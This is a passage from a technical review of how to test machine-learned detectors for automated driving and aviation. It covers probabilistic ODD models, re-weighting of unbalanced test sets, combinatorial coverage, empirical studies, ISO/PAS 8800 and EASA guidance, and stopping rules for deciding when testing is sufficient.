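Both columns keep the original marginals of 5% snow and 20% cold days. A *coupling* is a joint distribution that preserves given marginals. If the modeller had entered 5% snow but only 3% cold days, no coupling could satisfy the rule, and the conflict would expose a mistake in the inputs.

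Other dependencies are only tendencies. High-speed railway lines usually consist of longer sections of track than urban lines, but not always. The modeller describes the tendency as a function F, which assigns a typical section length to each type of line. The program then finds the coupling p that minimises

Σ p(x, y) × |y − F(x)|

where x is the type of line, y is the length class and the sum runs over all combinations. This makes the average distance from the described tendency as small as the marginals allow. It is called an *optimal transport* problem because the same mathematics gives the cheapest way to move goods between places.

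Real dependencies are usually looser than this minimum, so the modeller can add noise, controlled by a number β. A combination d classes away from the tendency gets a weight of exp(−βd²), and the program rescales the weights until the marginals are right again. In the following invented example, half of the track sections belong to urban lines and half to high-speed lines, and 60% of all sections are short.

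| Track section | Independent (β = 0) | Some noise (β = 1) | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, short | 30% | 41% | 50% |
| Urban, long | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| High-speed, short | 30% | 19% | 10% |
| High-speed, long | 20% | 31% | 40% |

The marginals are the same in all three columns, but the share of short high-speed sections varies from 10% to 30%. If a detector failed only on those sections, the choice of β could change its estimated failure rate by a factor of three. Modellers without real data have to guess β, but Wiesbrock notes that those with data can check such parameters, for instance with correlation tests.

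Once the couplings are complete, the program turns them into a Bayesian network and uses it to generate tests:

1. It arranges the factors so that each one comes after the factors it depends on.
2. It draws a value for each factor in turn, with probabilities that depend on the values already drawn. The result is an abstract test.
3. It replaces each range with an exact number. A "fast" vehicle, defined as one travelling at 50 to 150 km/h, might get a speed of 87 km/h.
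4. A simulator renders the scene as a concrete test.

Repeating these steps produces a representative sample if the model is right. To test one group, such as children, the tester fixes that value and draws the others from their conditional probabilities.

The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON to generate scenes for testing an object detector on railways. In Wiesbrock's own demonstration, a train and two cars move independently. He acknowledges that this ignores that drivers typically slow down as they approach a crossing. Samples from that model would therefore misrepresent the speed of cars reaching the track, which matters for an obstacle detector.

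### Individual tests, every cell or a representative sample

Some designers of tests for learned components do not want a representative sample. Gladisch and colleagues write that they are "interested in each individual test and not in an aggregate result". They assume that a test set for a safety-critical system must contain every known relevant effect, however rare. Stefani and colleagues go further and aim for a test in every cell that remains in their model, however unlikely that cell is. In this view, a model of probabilities does not raise coverage, though it can help testers decide which empty cells to fill first.

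Gladisch and colleagues' approach works best for finding severe weaknesses. If a detector fails in half of the images in a cell, five tests have a 97% chance of including a failure. For milder weaknesses, individual results are hard to interpret. A detector that exactly meets a required success rate of 99.9% would still fail on about 922 of 921,600 images. The team would have to check whether those failures cluster in particular cells, which requires knowing each cell's failure rate.

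Covering every cell does not depend on estimated probabilities, so the covered cells remain covered if the mix of traffic changes but the ODD stays the same. However, the tester may spend as much effort on an extremely rare combination as on one that occurs every minute. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and allow testers to drop combinations of negligible probability if the certification authority agrees.

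That exception needs a limit on the total probability of the dropped cells. Suppose a team drops 1,000 cells that each account for one encounter in a million, or 0.1% of encounters in total. If the system failed in all of them, those failures alone would reach the maximum allowed by a constraint that requires 99.9% success. Even a limit on the total would not protect a small group of people who appear only in the dropped cells.

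A representative sample can also hide such a group, and the smaller the group, the less its failures affect the average. In Wiesbrock's railway example, the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate of 1 in 100 million and almost never misses people with light skin, so the average miss rate over the two equally sized groups is close to the limit. If people with dark skin made up only 10% of the population, the average would fall to about a fifth of the limit, although the risk to each of them would be unchanged.

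Two years before that example appeared, Wiesbrock and Großmann suggested addressing such concerns by including every skin colour equally often in the tests. This is not enough, because the groups in the example are already equal in size and the average still looks acceptable. Wiesbrock now calls for the limit to hold in each group separately, with tests drawn from that group's conditional distribution. This is the right requirement, but proving that a system meets it by testing alone would take about 300 million consecutive passes per group.

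The disagreement is partly about what the tests are for. A team should seek out rare and difficult cells to find failures, but it needs to know how common each cell is to estimate the overall failure rate. To check the safety constraint for children at dusk, it needs a success rate for that group alone.

### Re-weighting an unbalanced test set

A team can use one test set for both purposes if it weights the results as in importance sampling, dividing each cell's occurrence probability by its share of the tests. In the first tester's set, dogs make up 10% of the images but 42.9% of the population, so each dog counts 4.29 times. Each cat counts 0.63 times. An equivalent method is to measure the accuracy in each group and combine the results:

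(3/7) × 85% + (4/7) × 95% = 90.7%

The second tester gets the same answer from 900 dogs and 100 cats. Wiesbrock recommends this for existing test sets, including combinatorial ones, which softens his claim that their results are invalid. Each image needs labels detailed enough to assign it to a cell, but adding labels is usually easier than collecting a new representative set.

Re-weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. For an accuracy combined from several groups, it is

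√( Σ φ² × a(1 − a) / n )

where φ is the occurrence probability of a group, a its accuracy and n the number of tests in it. The table gives the result for four ways to choose 1,000 images.

| Dogs | Cats | Accuracy before weighting | Accuracy after weighting | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 94% | 90.7% | 1.59 |
| 900 | 100 | 86% | 90.7% | 1.35 |
| 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 0.90 |
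| 551 | 449 | 89.5% | 90.7% | 0.88 |

The estimate of overall accuracy from the first tester's set has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for a proportional sample. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 dogs, because each dog's result is given a weight of more than four. The first tester's 1,000 images therefore give an estimate only as precise as one from a proportional sample of about 325.

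The last row is slightly better than the proportional sample because it includes more of the animals whose results vary most. This is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group tests in proportion to φ√(a(1 − a)). Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend the method, but their formula leaves out the square root. Their formula would select 668 dogs and 332 cats, and the standard error would be no lower than the proportional sample's.

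Neyman allocation is designed to estimate overall accuracy, so it can be a poor choice for testing a safety constraint. For the detector that misses half of the children at dusk, it would assign only about 156 of 10,000 tests to those children. That is enough to reveal a serious problem, but if the detector were improved, the team would need 2,995 passes to show a 99.9% success rate for this group.

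The weights are also only as accurate as the occurrence probabilities used to compute them. If a team assumes that children at dusk make up 1 in 1,000 encounters and the true figure is 1 in 100, its estimate of the failure rate will be four times too low. Weights cannot correct an unrepresentative selection within a cell either. If every dog in the test set is a Labrador, counting each one 4.29 times adds no information about poodles.

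### Cells without any tests

Re-weighting fails for an empty cell, because the weight would be the cell's occurrence probability divided by zero, and there is no test result to multiply by it. Suppose a third tester uses 1,000 cats and no dogs, and measures an accuracy of 95%. The overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 54.3%, if the system recognised no dogs, to 97.1%, if it recognised every dog, and the test results do not narrow this range.

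Every cell needs test data when the tester wants to estimate accuracy in the ODD from existing tests, as the sample of 1,000 cats shows. Wiesbrock states this requirement mathematically but mistakenly applies it to the reverse calculation, in which the tester predicts the result of a combinatorial test set from a model of the ODD.

Covering arrays normally leave cells empty. The 21 pairwise tests for the junction model can fill at most 21 of its 9,216 cells. The tester can merge cells until each group contains some tests, for example by grouping them only by type of person and time of day, but would then have to assume that the few tests in each group represent every kind of street, sky and pose in it.

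Cells with very few tests cause a related problem. If a cell passes all four of its tests, its observed failure rate is zero, which is almost certainly too low for a difficult cell. When planning further tests, Wiesbrock and Großmann replace a rate of zero with 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tests so far. This ensures the cell receives more tests, but it sets the failure rate at 20% after four passes. If a team used this rule for its final estimate with four tests in each of the 9,216 cells, it would report a failure rate of at least 20% even for a perfect detector.

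If the empty cells are rare enough, the tester can instead count every encounter in them as a failure. Suppose they make up 0.05% of encounters. This adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is 5% of the failure rate allowed when the required success rate is 99%, but half of what is allowed when it is 99.9%. If the empty cells include all the children at dusk, the tester still has to collect images of that group, because the constraint sets a separate success rate for it.

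## Running the tests and what studies have found

A tester who needs images of children at dusk can search existing photographs, render scenes in a simulator, darken daytime photographs or stage crossings on a test track. Each method turns an abstract test into concrete ones, and each can produce failures that the detector didn't cause. The tester has to rule these out before judging whether the chosen combinations revealed real weaknesses.

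### From an abstract test to a concrete one

Searching is the cheapest method if the photographs already have labels for every factor, but those labels can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "child at dusk", but 20 of them show a bollard and no child. A perfect detector would draw no box around the bollards, so it would score 98% and fail a 99% requirement. A wrong label is harder to notice when it adds a success. If an adult is labelled "child" and the detector finds the adult, the test counts that as a success for children.

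Testers who review only the failed tests will find the bollards but miss the adults, so they should also check a sample of the passed tests. It helps if two people label that sample independently, since any disagreement points to a wrong label or an ambiguous picture.

Rendering largely avoids this problem because the simulator records where it places each object. Its typical error is an artefact, a feature of the simulation that real scenes lack. For example, rendered children may have unnaturally sharp outlines, which could make them too easy to detect. To check for artefacts, a tester can recreate real photographs in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. If the detector finds 90 of 100 real children and 90 of their 100 rendered copies, but misses different children in each set, the simulator is not reproducing the causes of failure.

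Altering an existing photograph keeps the real street, and the original label usually still applies. The main risk is that the picture becomes unrealistic. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a filter that whitens the whole image evenly makes a nearby pedestrian too faint. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which increases as a set of altered images becomes more different from the originals. For one dataset, images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. For another, two sets of alterations had the same KID, but only one left the object recognisable. A tester can use KID to screen out the worst combinations of alterations, but a person still has to look at the pictures.

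Altering a test input can also make its label wrong. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a comparison in which test generators often failed to preserve the correct label. Automatic checks generally agreed with human judgement but worked less well on complex datasets.

Some alterations leave the test input unchanged. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) used altered pictures and misspelt questions to test models that answer questions about pictures. About 42% of their tests duplicated others, for instance because a random edit had selected no word in a short question. Such a test appears to cover both blur and typing errors, although its question contains no typing error. Comparing the pixels and the text exactly, as they did, reveals the duplicates.

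The order of alterations matters too. Blurring an image after adding noise smooths the noise, but blurring it first leaves the noise sharp. With three alterations at five strengths each, there are 216 combinations (including those that leave out some or all of them), but 916 if every order counts separately.

On a test track the light and the sensors are real, but the conditions may not match the plan. If a dummy pedestrian starts late, for example, the car is already closer than planned. The tester should measure the light, speed and distance during each run and assign the run to the cell that matches those measurements, even if the intended cell stays empty. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with experts from industry and research, many of whom said that translating a desired condition into a test was a recurring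 challenge.

### Predicting combined effects from smaller tests

If a few factors at a time explain most failures, results under one or two difficult conditions should predict results under three or four. Arif and colleagues used a tool, TestifAI, to test this prediction on five trained models. The models' tasks were classifying handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and pairs of questions, and detecting objects in street scenes.

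For each model, the researchers chose three alterations, such as brightness, contrast and blur, each at five strengths. They measured the model's accuracy on the 91 combinations with at most two alterations and used the results to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest then predicted accuracy on the 125 combinations with all three alterations. The researchers checked these predictions by measuring the model's accuracy on those combinations.

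Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although this figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. The paper's summary gives an error of less than 7% for groups of combinations. But in one benchmark, the error reached 10.9 percentage points for the group with all three alterations at strength 3 or higher, where a safety tester most needs an accurate figure.

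Skipping the 125 combinations saves 58% of the model runs. Stopping each test once its accuracy had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% for four of the five models.

The baseline was a forest trained on the same number of combinations, drawn at random from the whole set. It predicted the remaining results less accurately, both with three alterations and with four. This is reasonable evidence that small combinations contain information about larger ones.

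It is weaker evidence that testers can skip the larger ones. The researchers chose the forest's settings by checking them against real results with three alterations, and a team that skipped those tests would not have those results. They also define the error as predicted minus true accuracy but call positive errors pessimistic. Positive errors are in fact optimistic, because the prediction is above the true accuracy, and optimistic errors are the dangerous ones for a safety constraint.

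An error of a few percentage points is far too large to support a claim of a 99% success rate. The predictions are more useful for deciding what to test next, starting with the combinations where the forest predicts the lowest accuracy.

### Failures that a reduced suite misses

Finding out what a reduced test suite misses requires running the full one. Wan and Wang did this for 1,500 questions about pictures. They asked each question in its original form, with 20 altered versions of its picture (five kinds of alteration at four strengths), with 20 altered wordings, and with all 400 combinations of the two. Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters produced 2.6 million answers in total.

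One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly in their unaltered form and under all 40 single alterations. When the researchers combined alterations, the model failed only about 0.5% of the tests on these questions, but it failed at least once on 155 of the questions, or 29%. That share would probably grow if the researchers tried more combinations, because each one gives the model another chance to fail on a question. The 29% doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

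Reducing the suite to the 25 combinations in which both alterations are at full strength misses some failures. Of the 448 questions that passed all 25, 63 (14%) failed at least one other combination. For the newer Qwen3-VL, 63 of 551 (11%) did. Testing the 100 combinations in which both alterations had equal strength lowered these shares to 8% and 7%.

A model can pass the strongest alterations and fail milder ones. This may be partly because Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a typing error at strength 3 can affect a different word from one at strength 4. They made only one version of each combination per question, so we cannot tell from their results whether a combination is difficult in general or one particular edit happened to be difficult.

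They also compared several ways to choose 25 tests. The table covers questions with at least one combined failure and shows the share for which those tests found a failure.

| Model | Random | Pairwise covering array | Strongest first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
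| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |

The four factors in the covering arrays were the kind and strength of each of the two alterations. The arrays did better than random tests but worse than the simple rule of starting with the strongest alterations. Their lead over random tests may be slightly overstated, because when a test in an array duplicated an earlier one, the researchers replaced it with a test chosen by the strongest-first rule.

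The figures for covering arrays are averages over 64 arrays. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found failures in 41% of the affected questions and the best in 61%, although all had full pairwise coverage. Suites with the same coverage can therefore differ greatly in how many failures they find.

The last column shows defect-based selection, which means choosing tests based on earlier failures. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often the other three models had failed on them, using different pictures from those in the final comparison. Testing in this order found the most failures for every model in the table, though for BLIP-2 its lead over the strongest-first rule could be due to chance.

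Building the ranking from scratch took 327,000 to 420,000 model runs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for testing a new model on 300 questions. It makes more sense for a team that already has results from earlier versions. A team with a new pedestrian detector, for example, could start with the combinations in which the previous detector missed the most people. It should still set aside some tests for other combinations, because retraining can introduce failures that the old detector never had.

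### Feature interactions in cruise control

In *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Birkemeyer and Schaefer studied adaptive cruise control in simulated motorway traffic. Their scenario model has 197 features, each describing one element such as a kind of road, another vehicle or a range of rainfall. These features can be combined into 152 trillion scenarios.

To measure how well a suite finds faults, the researchers created 62 *mutants*, copies of the cruise control that each contain one deliberate error. A suite detects a mutant if the error leads to a safety-critical incident in at least one scenario. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

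Suites of 7 scenarios were enough to include every feature, and suites of 80 included every pair of features. The larger suites detected more mutants, as expected with eleven times as many scenarios. Comparing them with random suites of the same size is more useful. The random suites had similar median scores but varied more from one suite to the next. Birkemeyer and Schaefer generated ten suites with each method, but a development team would normally run only one, so the main benefit of covering pairs would be a lower risk of getting a suite that detects unusually few mutants.

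The choice of exact values also mattered. In the basic version, experts had divided each numerical property, such as speed or rainfall, into three ranges. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues proposed fixing only the discrete parts of a scenario and sampling the numerical values separately. In suites of 7 scenarios, random values led to better suites than the experts' ranges, but in suites of 80 the median scores were similar. A small suite tests each range only a few times, so a poorly chosen value has more effect.

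Another comparison favours combinatorial testing more clearly. NIST's web page *Autonomous Systems* quotes work by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) on automated driving. Their three-way combinatorial tests found every type of fault they were looking for, while search-based and random tests did not do so in every experiment. The quoted passage does not give the number of tests for each method, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from better test selection.

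Mutants make comparisons easy because researchers know how many faults there are. But a deliberate error is more like a programmer's mistake than a gap in what a model has learned. A wrong sign in a formula may cause an incident whenever a car ahead brakes. A gap in what a detector has learned may make it miss only certain children in certain coats.

### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers measure coverage of the network's internal activity instead of its inputs. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. DeepCT, a method from 2018, extends this to combinations of neurons in the same layer. If each neuron counts as either active or inactive, each pair of neurons has four combinations, so the 4,950 pairs in a layer of 100 neurons have 19,800 combinations in total.

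Testing combinations of neurons is mathematically similar to pairwise testing, but the neurons have no agreed meaning. A tester who finds that no test covers "child, dusk" knows which picture to look for, but one who finds that no test activates neurons 12 and 57 together doesn't know which driving situation is missing, or whether any situation would activate both.

The evidence linking neuron coverage to failures is also poor. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025. Yan and others (2024), for example, compared test suites of equal size with different proportions of images designed to fool the network. Measures based on neuron outputs did not rise with the number of errors found, but *surprise coverage* did. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal response to an input differs from its responses to the training data.

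A 2019 experiment helps explain why neuron coverage first looked promising. A team led by Li, separate from the one that studied pedestrian detectors, found that test suites with high coverage revealed many errors mainly because they contained deliberately misleading inputs. On natural inputs, the team found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the misclassification rate.

Many later studies compare coverage with the model's own uncertainty as a way to select tests. Weiss and others (2022) found that DeepGini, which selects the inputs a classifier is least certain about, performed better overall than coverage measures. Wang and others (2024) found that one form of surprise coverage did better than uncertainty. Guo and others conclude that increasing structural coverage does not necessarily improve error detection, and call for measures more closely tied to a test's purpose.

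The evidence for input coverage is stronger in ordinary software. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects. The same may not hold for a learned component, given the spread among Wan and Wang's 64 covering arrays.

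### Wrong outputs and broken constraints

Most of these experiments count wrong outputs, such as calling a black object brown, without testing whether the errors could injure anyone. Even the street-scene detector in the TestifAI experiments processed separate images and did not control a car. Birkemeyer and Schaefer did count safety-critical incidents, but they had inserted the errors that caused them.

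A tester can connect single-image tests to simulations by turning the worst combinations into complete encounters. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 50 altered images. The tester simulates each one as a drive towards the pedestrian and checks whether the detector returns a box before the distance falls to 25 m. At five minutes per simulation, this takes about four hours. Some of the misses will probably last only a few frames. The tester should also include some combinations that passed as single images, because a detector that finds a child at 15 m may have done so too late.

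Fair comparisons with random testing are also less common than they should be. A fair comparison uses the same number of random tests and counts the failures that each method finds. When Gladisch and colleagues compared covering arrays with random tests for the junction model, they counted the pairs of values that each set of tests missed rather than the pedestrians that the system missed. It is therefore unknown whether the 21-test array finds more missed pedestrians than 21 random tests would.

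A team can answer this question for its own detector by running several different 21-test arrays and an equal number of random 21-test suites, then counting the failing combinations each suite reveals. It needs several suites of each kind because, as the cruise control results suggest, the two kinds may differ in how much their counts vary rather than in their average.

### Reading a failing combination

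A failed test from the ten-factor junction model contains 45 pairs of values, any of which could have caused the failure. In ordinary software, a tester can often rule out a pair that also appears in a passing test. This reasoning is unreliable for a learned component, because a single pass does not show that the pair is harmless.

The tester should first repeat the failed test exactly and check that the oracle was right. Wan and Wang repeated every combined failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. They also repeated an equal number of comparable tests that had passed, of which 0.27% failed for one model and 0.64% for the other. Those low rates alone don't rule out random variation, because at 0.27% per test, 400 tests of a question would produce about one false failure. The 90% recurrence rate is stronger evidence against random variation.

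They also reviewed 71 recorded failures by hand, choosing cases where the evidence looked weakest. After they settled disputes about synonyms, reference answers and format, 57 still counted as failures. An automatic grader had wrongly rejected four answers.

If the failure recurs, the tester makes new concrete tests of the same cell. In an invented example, a detector misses a distant, partly hidden child at dusk. The tester renders 100 such children with different clothes and backgrounds, and the detector misses 60. If it had missed only one or two, the cause would more likely be something particular to the original image, such as the child's coat. The tester then changes one factor at a time and renders 100 images for each change.

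| Change to the cell | Children or adults missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Adult instead of child | 57 |
| Full view instead of partly hidden | 58 |
| Day instead of dusk | 8 |
| Near instead of far | 11 |

Age and visibility make little difference here, but light and distance both matter. To find out whether they do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest, the tester also needs results for children who are near the car by day. Suppose the detector misses 2 out of 100 of them. Its success rate is then 98% in the easiest condition, 92% at a distance and 89% at dusk. If distance and dusk acted independently, the expected success rate with both would be

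0.92 × 0.89 / 0.98 ≈ 0.84

or about 16 misses in 100. The detector actually missed 60, so the two factors interact. If distance alone were the problem, the detector would miss distant children almost as often by day as at dusk.

Arif and colleagues propose a similar check but leave out the division. If accuracy is 90% with one alteration and 80% with another, they expect 72% with both. This counts the model's ordinary errors twice. Their street-scene detector is 82.2% accurate on unaltered images, so two alterations with no effect would each leave it at 82.2%. Multiplying the two figures predicts 67.6%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the alterations interact.

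With altered photographs, the tester can make the comparison on each image separately. Wan and Wang looked for cases in which the model answered correctly without alterations and with each alteration alone, but wrongly with both. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "black", when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question contained a few confused characters, but answered "brown" with both changes. Average accuracy can hide such cases, because a new wrong answer on one image may be offset by a new right answer on another.

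Two conditions can show an interaction in pass-or-fail results even when neither makes the other worse, because separate small reductions in the confidence score can add up to a miss. The tester should therefore record the scores as well. If the effects only add up, training on more images of either condition might be enough. If the score falls much further than the sum of the two effects, the team probably needs training images that show both conditions together.

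Changing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose thick fog and complete darkness are each enough to make a detector miss a pedestrian. In a test with both, the detector still misses the pedestrian if the tester removes only the fog or only the darkness, so both factors look harmless. The tester can avoid this by also starting from an easy cell and adding one difficult value at a time.

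These comparisons require control over the scene, which accident investigators seldom have. NIST attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a lorry's white colour, its height, its angle, and a bright sky. The crash shows that the four together were dangerous, but not that all four were necessary. To find out which were necessary, testers would have to recreate the scene and change one factor at a time, for example by replacing the white lorry with a dark one.

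## Deciding that the testing is sufficient

A tester could keep recreating scenes and changing factors indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to put the car on the road. Current rules and standards describe the kinds of evidence this person should expect, but let the manufacturer set most of the numerical criteria.

### Rules, guidance and drafts

The most specific requests come from aviation. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It recommends that manufacturers check whether their test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it gives no percentage or number of images.

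Another, more concrete objective is that the evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters, first for the trained model and again for the finished component. This could mean covering every pair of parameters or every valid pair of their values. The ten-factor junction model has 45 pairs of factors and 321 valid pairs of values, and only covering all the pairs of values guarantees a test with a child at night. Even then, 21 tests would be enough, so an assessor should treat pairwise coverage as a minimum.

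All of this is guidance. EASA described the first paper in the series as giving manufacturers an early view of its possible expectations. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but as of September 2026 the detailed aviation specifications EASA drafted in response to it (NPA 2025-07) were still a proposal. The third issue of the concept paper was also still a proposal, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

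For cars, the main documents are international standards, which bind a company only if a law or contract requires them or the company claims to follow them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as those caused by a detector that works poorly in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its requirements and works through an example. Under these requirements, testers should derive test cases from a suitable combination of four methods: analysing the requirements, partitioning, boundary-value analysis and guessing likely errors from experience. Every test case needs a pass criterion, and the company must report any part of the input space where the component falls short. Combinatorial testing is not among the four methods, and the requirements Hawkins restates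 include no coverage level or success rate.

Other documents have less authority. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, on testing AI-based systems, is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) is a draft written for the research project KI-LOK. The project contributed it to the European standards body ETSI, but it is not an ETSI standard.

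### Counting the data in each part of the ODD

*Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a 2023 report by EASA and the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, proposes one way to check completeness. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the method divides the ODD into subspaces and checks that each contains enough examples. This is stricter than the DLR method, which counts a cell as covered after a single data point.

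ForMuLA does not specify how finely to divide the ODD. Its case study used only two factors, mission pattern and operating environment, and the researchers judged the result by looking at how the examples were distributed. That works for one small grid, but the junction model would need 45 grids to cover every pair of factors, and none of them would show whether the images of children at night include any icy streets.

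An assessor can set a minimum number of tests. If the constraint requires a 99% success rate in every subspace, each subspace needs at least 299 independent tests, and the report should list those that have fewer.

The ForMuLA check also relies on Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into equal steps and samples from every step. With two factors of ten steps each, ten samples can cover every step of both factors but only 10 of the 100 subspaces. A team that samples this way still has to count the examples in each subspace.

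### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins's example is a camera system that detects stop signs. The analysis starts from the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for which he gives no figure. Suppose the limit is one, and the car passes 100 stop signs in that distance. The system must then find 99% of them. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the limit for a single image can be lower. Hawkins sets three requirements:

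- the detector finds the stop sign in 95% of the images in which there is one within 80 m;
- it places the sign within 1.2 m of its true position;
- where there is no stop sign, it does not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".

The last requirement is ambiguous. It may mean that at least 99% of images without a sign must be free of false detections, or that the detector must never report a sign that isn't there with more than 99% confidence. On the first reading, a camera that takes 30 images per second could produce 18 false detections a minute and still meet the requirement.

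The developers then replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are right and how well the boxes fit. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of images with no false alarms scores 0.90, which meets the combined limit but not the original 95%. Hawkins notes that the team has to justify the combined limit against all three requirements, so an assessor should ask for that justification or for a separate result for each requirement.

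The limit applies across four levels of rain, four of fog, four glare angles, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the team needed images of every viable one. It had about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. If all the combinations are viable, that is an average of about 30 images per combination, but less than one per combination for each kind of sign. The team found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones, but Hawkins does not specify how many would have been enough.

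The images came from Germany, although the car is meant for UK roads. The team removed the signs that UK roads don't have, but the images still lack British signs that aren't used in Germany. So the German images alone cannot meet another of the team's requirements, which is to have an equal number of examples of every sign in the UK regulations.

People who had not worked on the detector assembled a separate set of images for the final test. It included extra images of extreme conditions and of difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. To use this result, an assessor needs to know how that level compares with the four fog levels in the requirement. Hawkins mentions that the company could limit the system to driving in fog up to a certain level, but the car would then need a way to measure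 fog.

### A stopping rule with four parts

An assessor can combine the techniques described so far into a stopping rule:

1. The tests include every t-way combination of the factors that the constraint names, with t chosen in advance.
2. The system passes its boundary tests.
3. A representative sample shows the required success rate for each group that the constraint names.
4. The team has resolved every failure or excluded its condition from the ODD.

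All four parts must hold for the same version of the detector. The fourth can be met even if some failures remain, because the third allows them. A failure counts as resolved if the team has fixed its cause and repeated the tests, or if new tests of the same situation show that it was an isolated miss within the permitted rate.

Coverage and boundary tests take little effort and can reveal severe faults early. The representative sample takes much more, and any change to the detector makes the sample's result obsolete, so the team should not start on it until the first two parts are met.

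The table applies the rule to the braking constraint, whose six groups are children and adults in each of three kinds of light. All the results are invented.

| Part | Requirement set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Each group appears with every value of every other factor (at least 30 abstract tests) | 100% |
| Boundaries | The software handles scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 correctly. The detector meets its required rate at each limit of height, distance, speed and light | Passed |
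| Success rate | At most 5 misses in about 10,500 encounters in each group | 0 to 4 misses in five groups, 9 for children at dusk |
| Failures | Every miss resolved, or its condition excluded | Unresolved: 7 of the 9 misses at dusk happened in fog |

The assessor should reject this evidence. Nine misses in 10,500 encounters is a success rate of 99.91%, which is slightly above the required 99.9% but too close to it to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. A plan that allowed nine misses would have needed about 15,700 encounters in that group.

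The team could justify excluding fog from the ODD only if the car can recognise fog and respond safely, for example by slowing down. That response needs its own tests. In Hawkins's example, the software that prepares the images can reject unsuitable ones, which could trigger a safe state. The team could not exclude children in dark coats in the same way, because changing the ODD does not keep them off the road.

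Excluding the foggy encounters after seeing which tests failed would make the remaining results too favourable, so the two misses left could not be treated as a pass. The team needs a new sample of encounters with children at dusk without fog.

### After the detector changes

Suppose the team retrains the detector on foggy images instead. The team can still use the constraint, the factor model, the covering array and the image labels, but the passing results apply only to the old version, so it has to run the tests again.

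According to EASA's concept paper, a manufacturer that reuses an approved model under new circumstances should evaluate its performance, stability and robustness again, even if the model only moves to a new computer. Using it at a different airport also calls for new data. Retraining changes the model itself, so it calls for at least as much retesting.

Small changes to a network matter too. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to make it run faster. If this lowers the score for a child from 0.504 to 0.497, and the threshold for braking lies between the two, the car no longer brakes.

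Retraining can introduce new failures even when it improves the average. Suppose the old version missed 14 of 1,000 children and the new one misses 10. If the old version found 8 of those 10, retraining has introduced 8 new failures. A report on a new version should therefore list the tests that the old version passed and the new one fails.

### Why a used test set stops measuring

If the developers add the 14 missed images to the training data, the next version may find all 1,000 children. That would show that it has learned those 14 images, but not that it misses fewer children in new images.

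The same problem can arise even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a failure rate of 1%, and runs each on 299 tests. Every version has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If the versions make independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the team would probably choose that one.

EASA warns that if a team changes the data or the training after an evaluation, the test set may become invalid, and the team would then need a new, independent one. An assessor can't tell from a dataset's name whether this has happened. EASA uses "test data set" for the data in the final evaluation, but Grossmann and colleagues treat the test data set as part of building the model and want independent testing as well. In Hawkins's example, the developers use "internal test data" to choose among many candidate models and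 "verification data" to get the final result. "Validation" is also ambiguous. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that in machine learning it means frequent checks by the developers, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment. The assessor should ask who used each dataset and what they changed afterwards.

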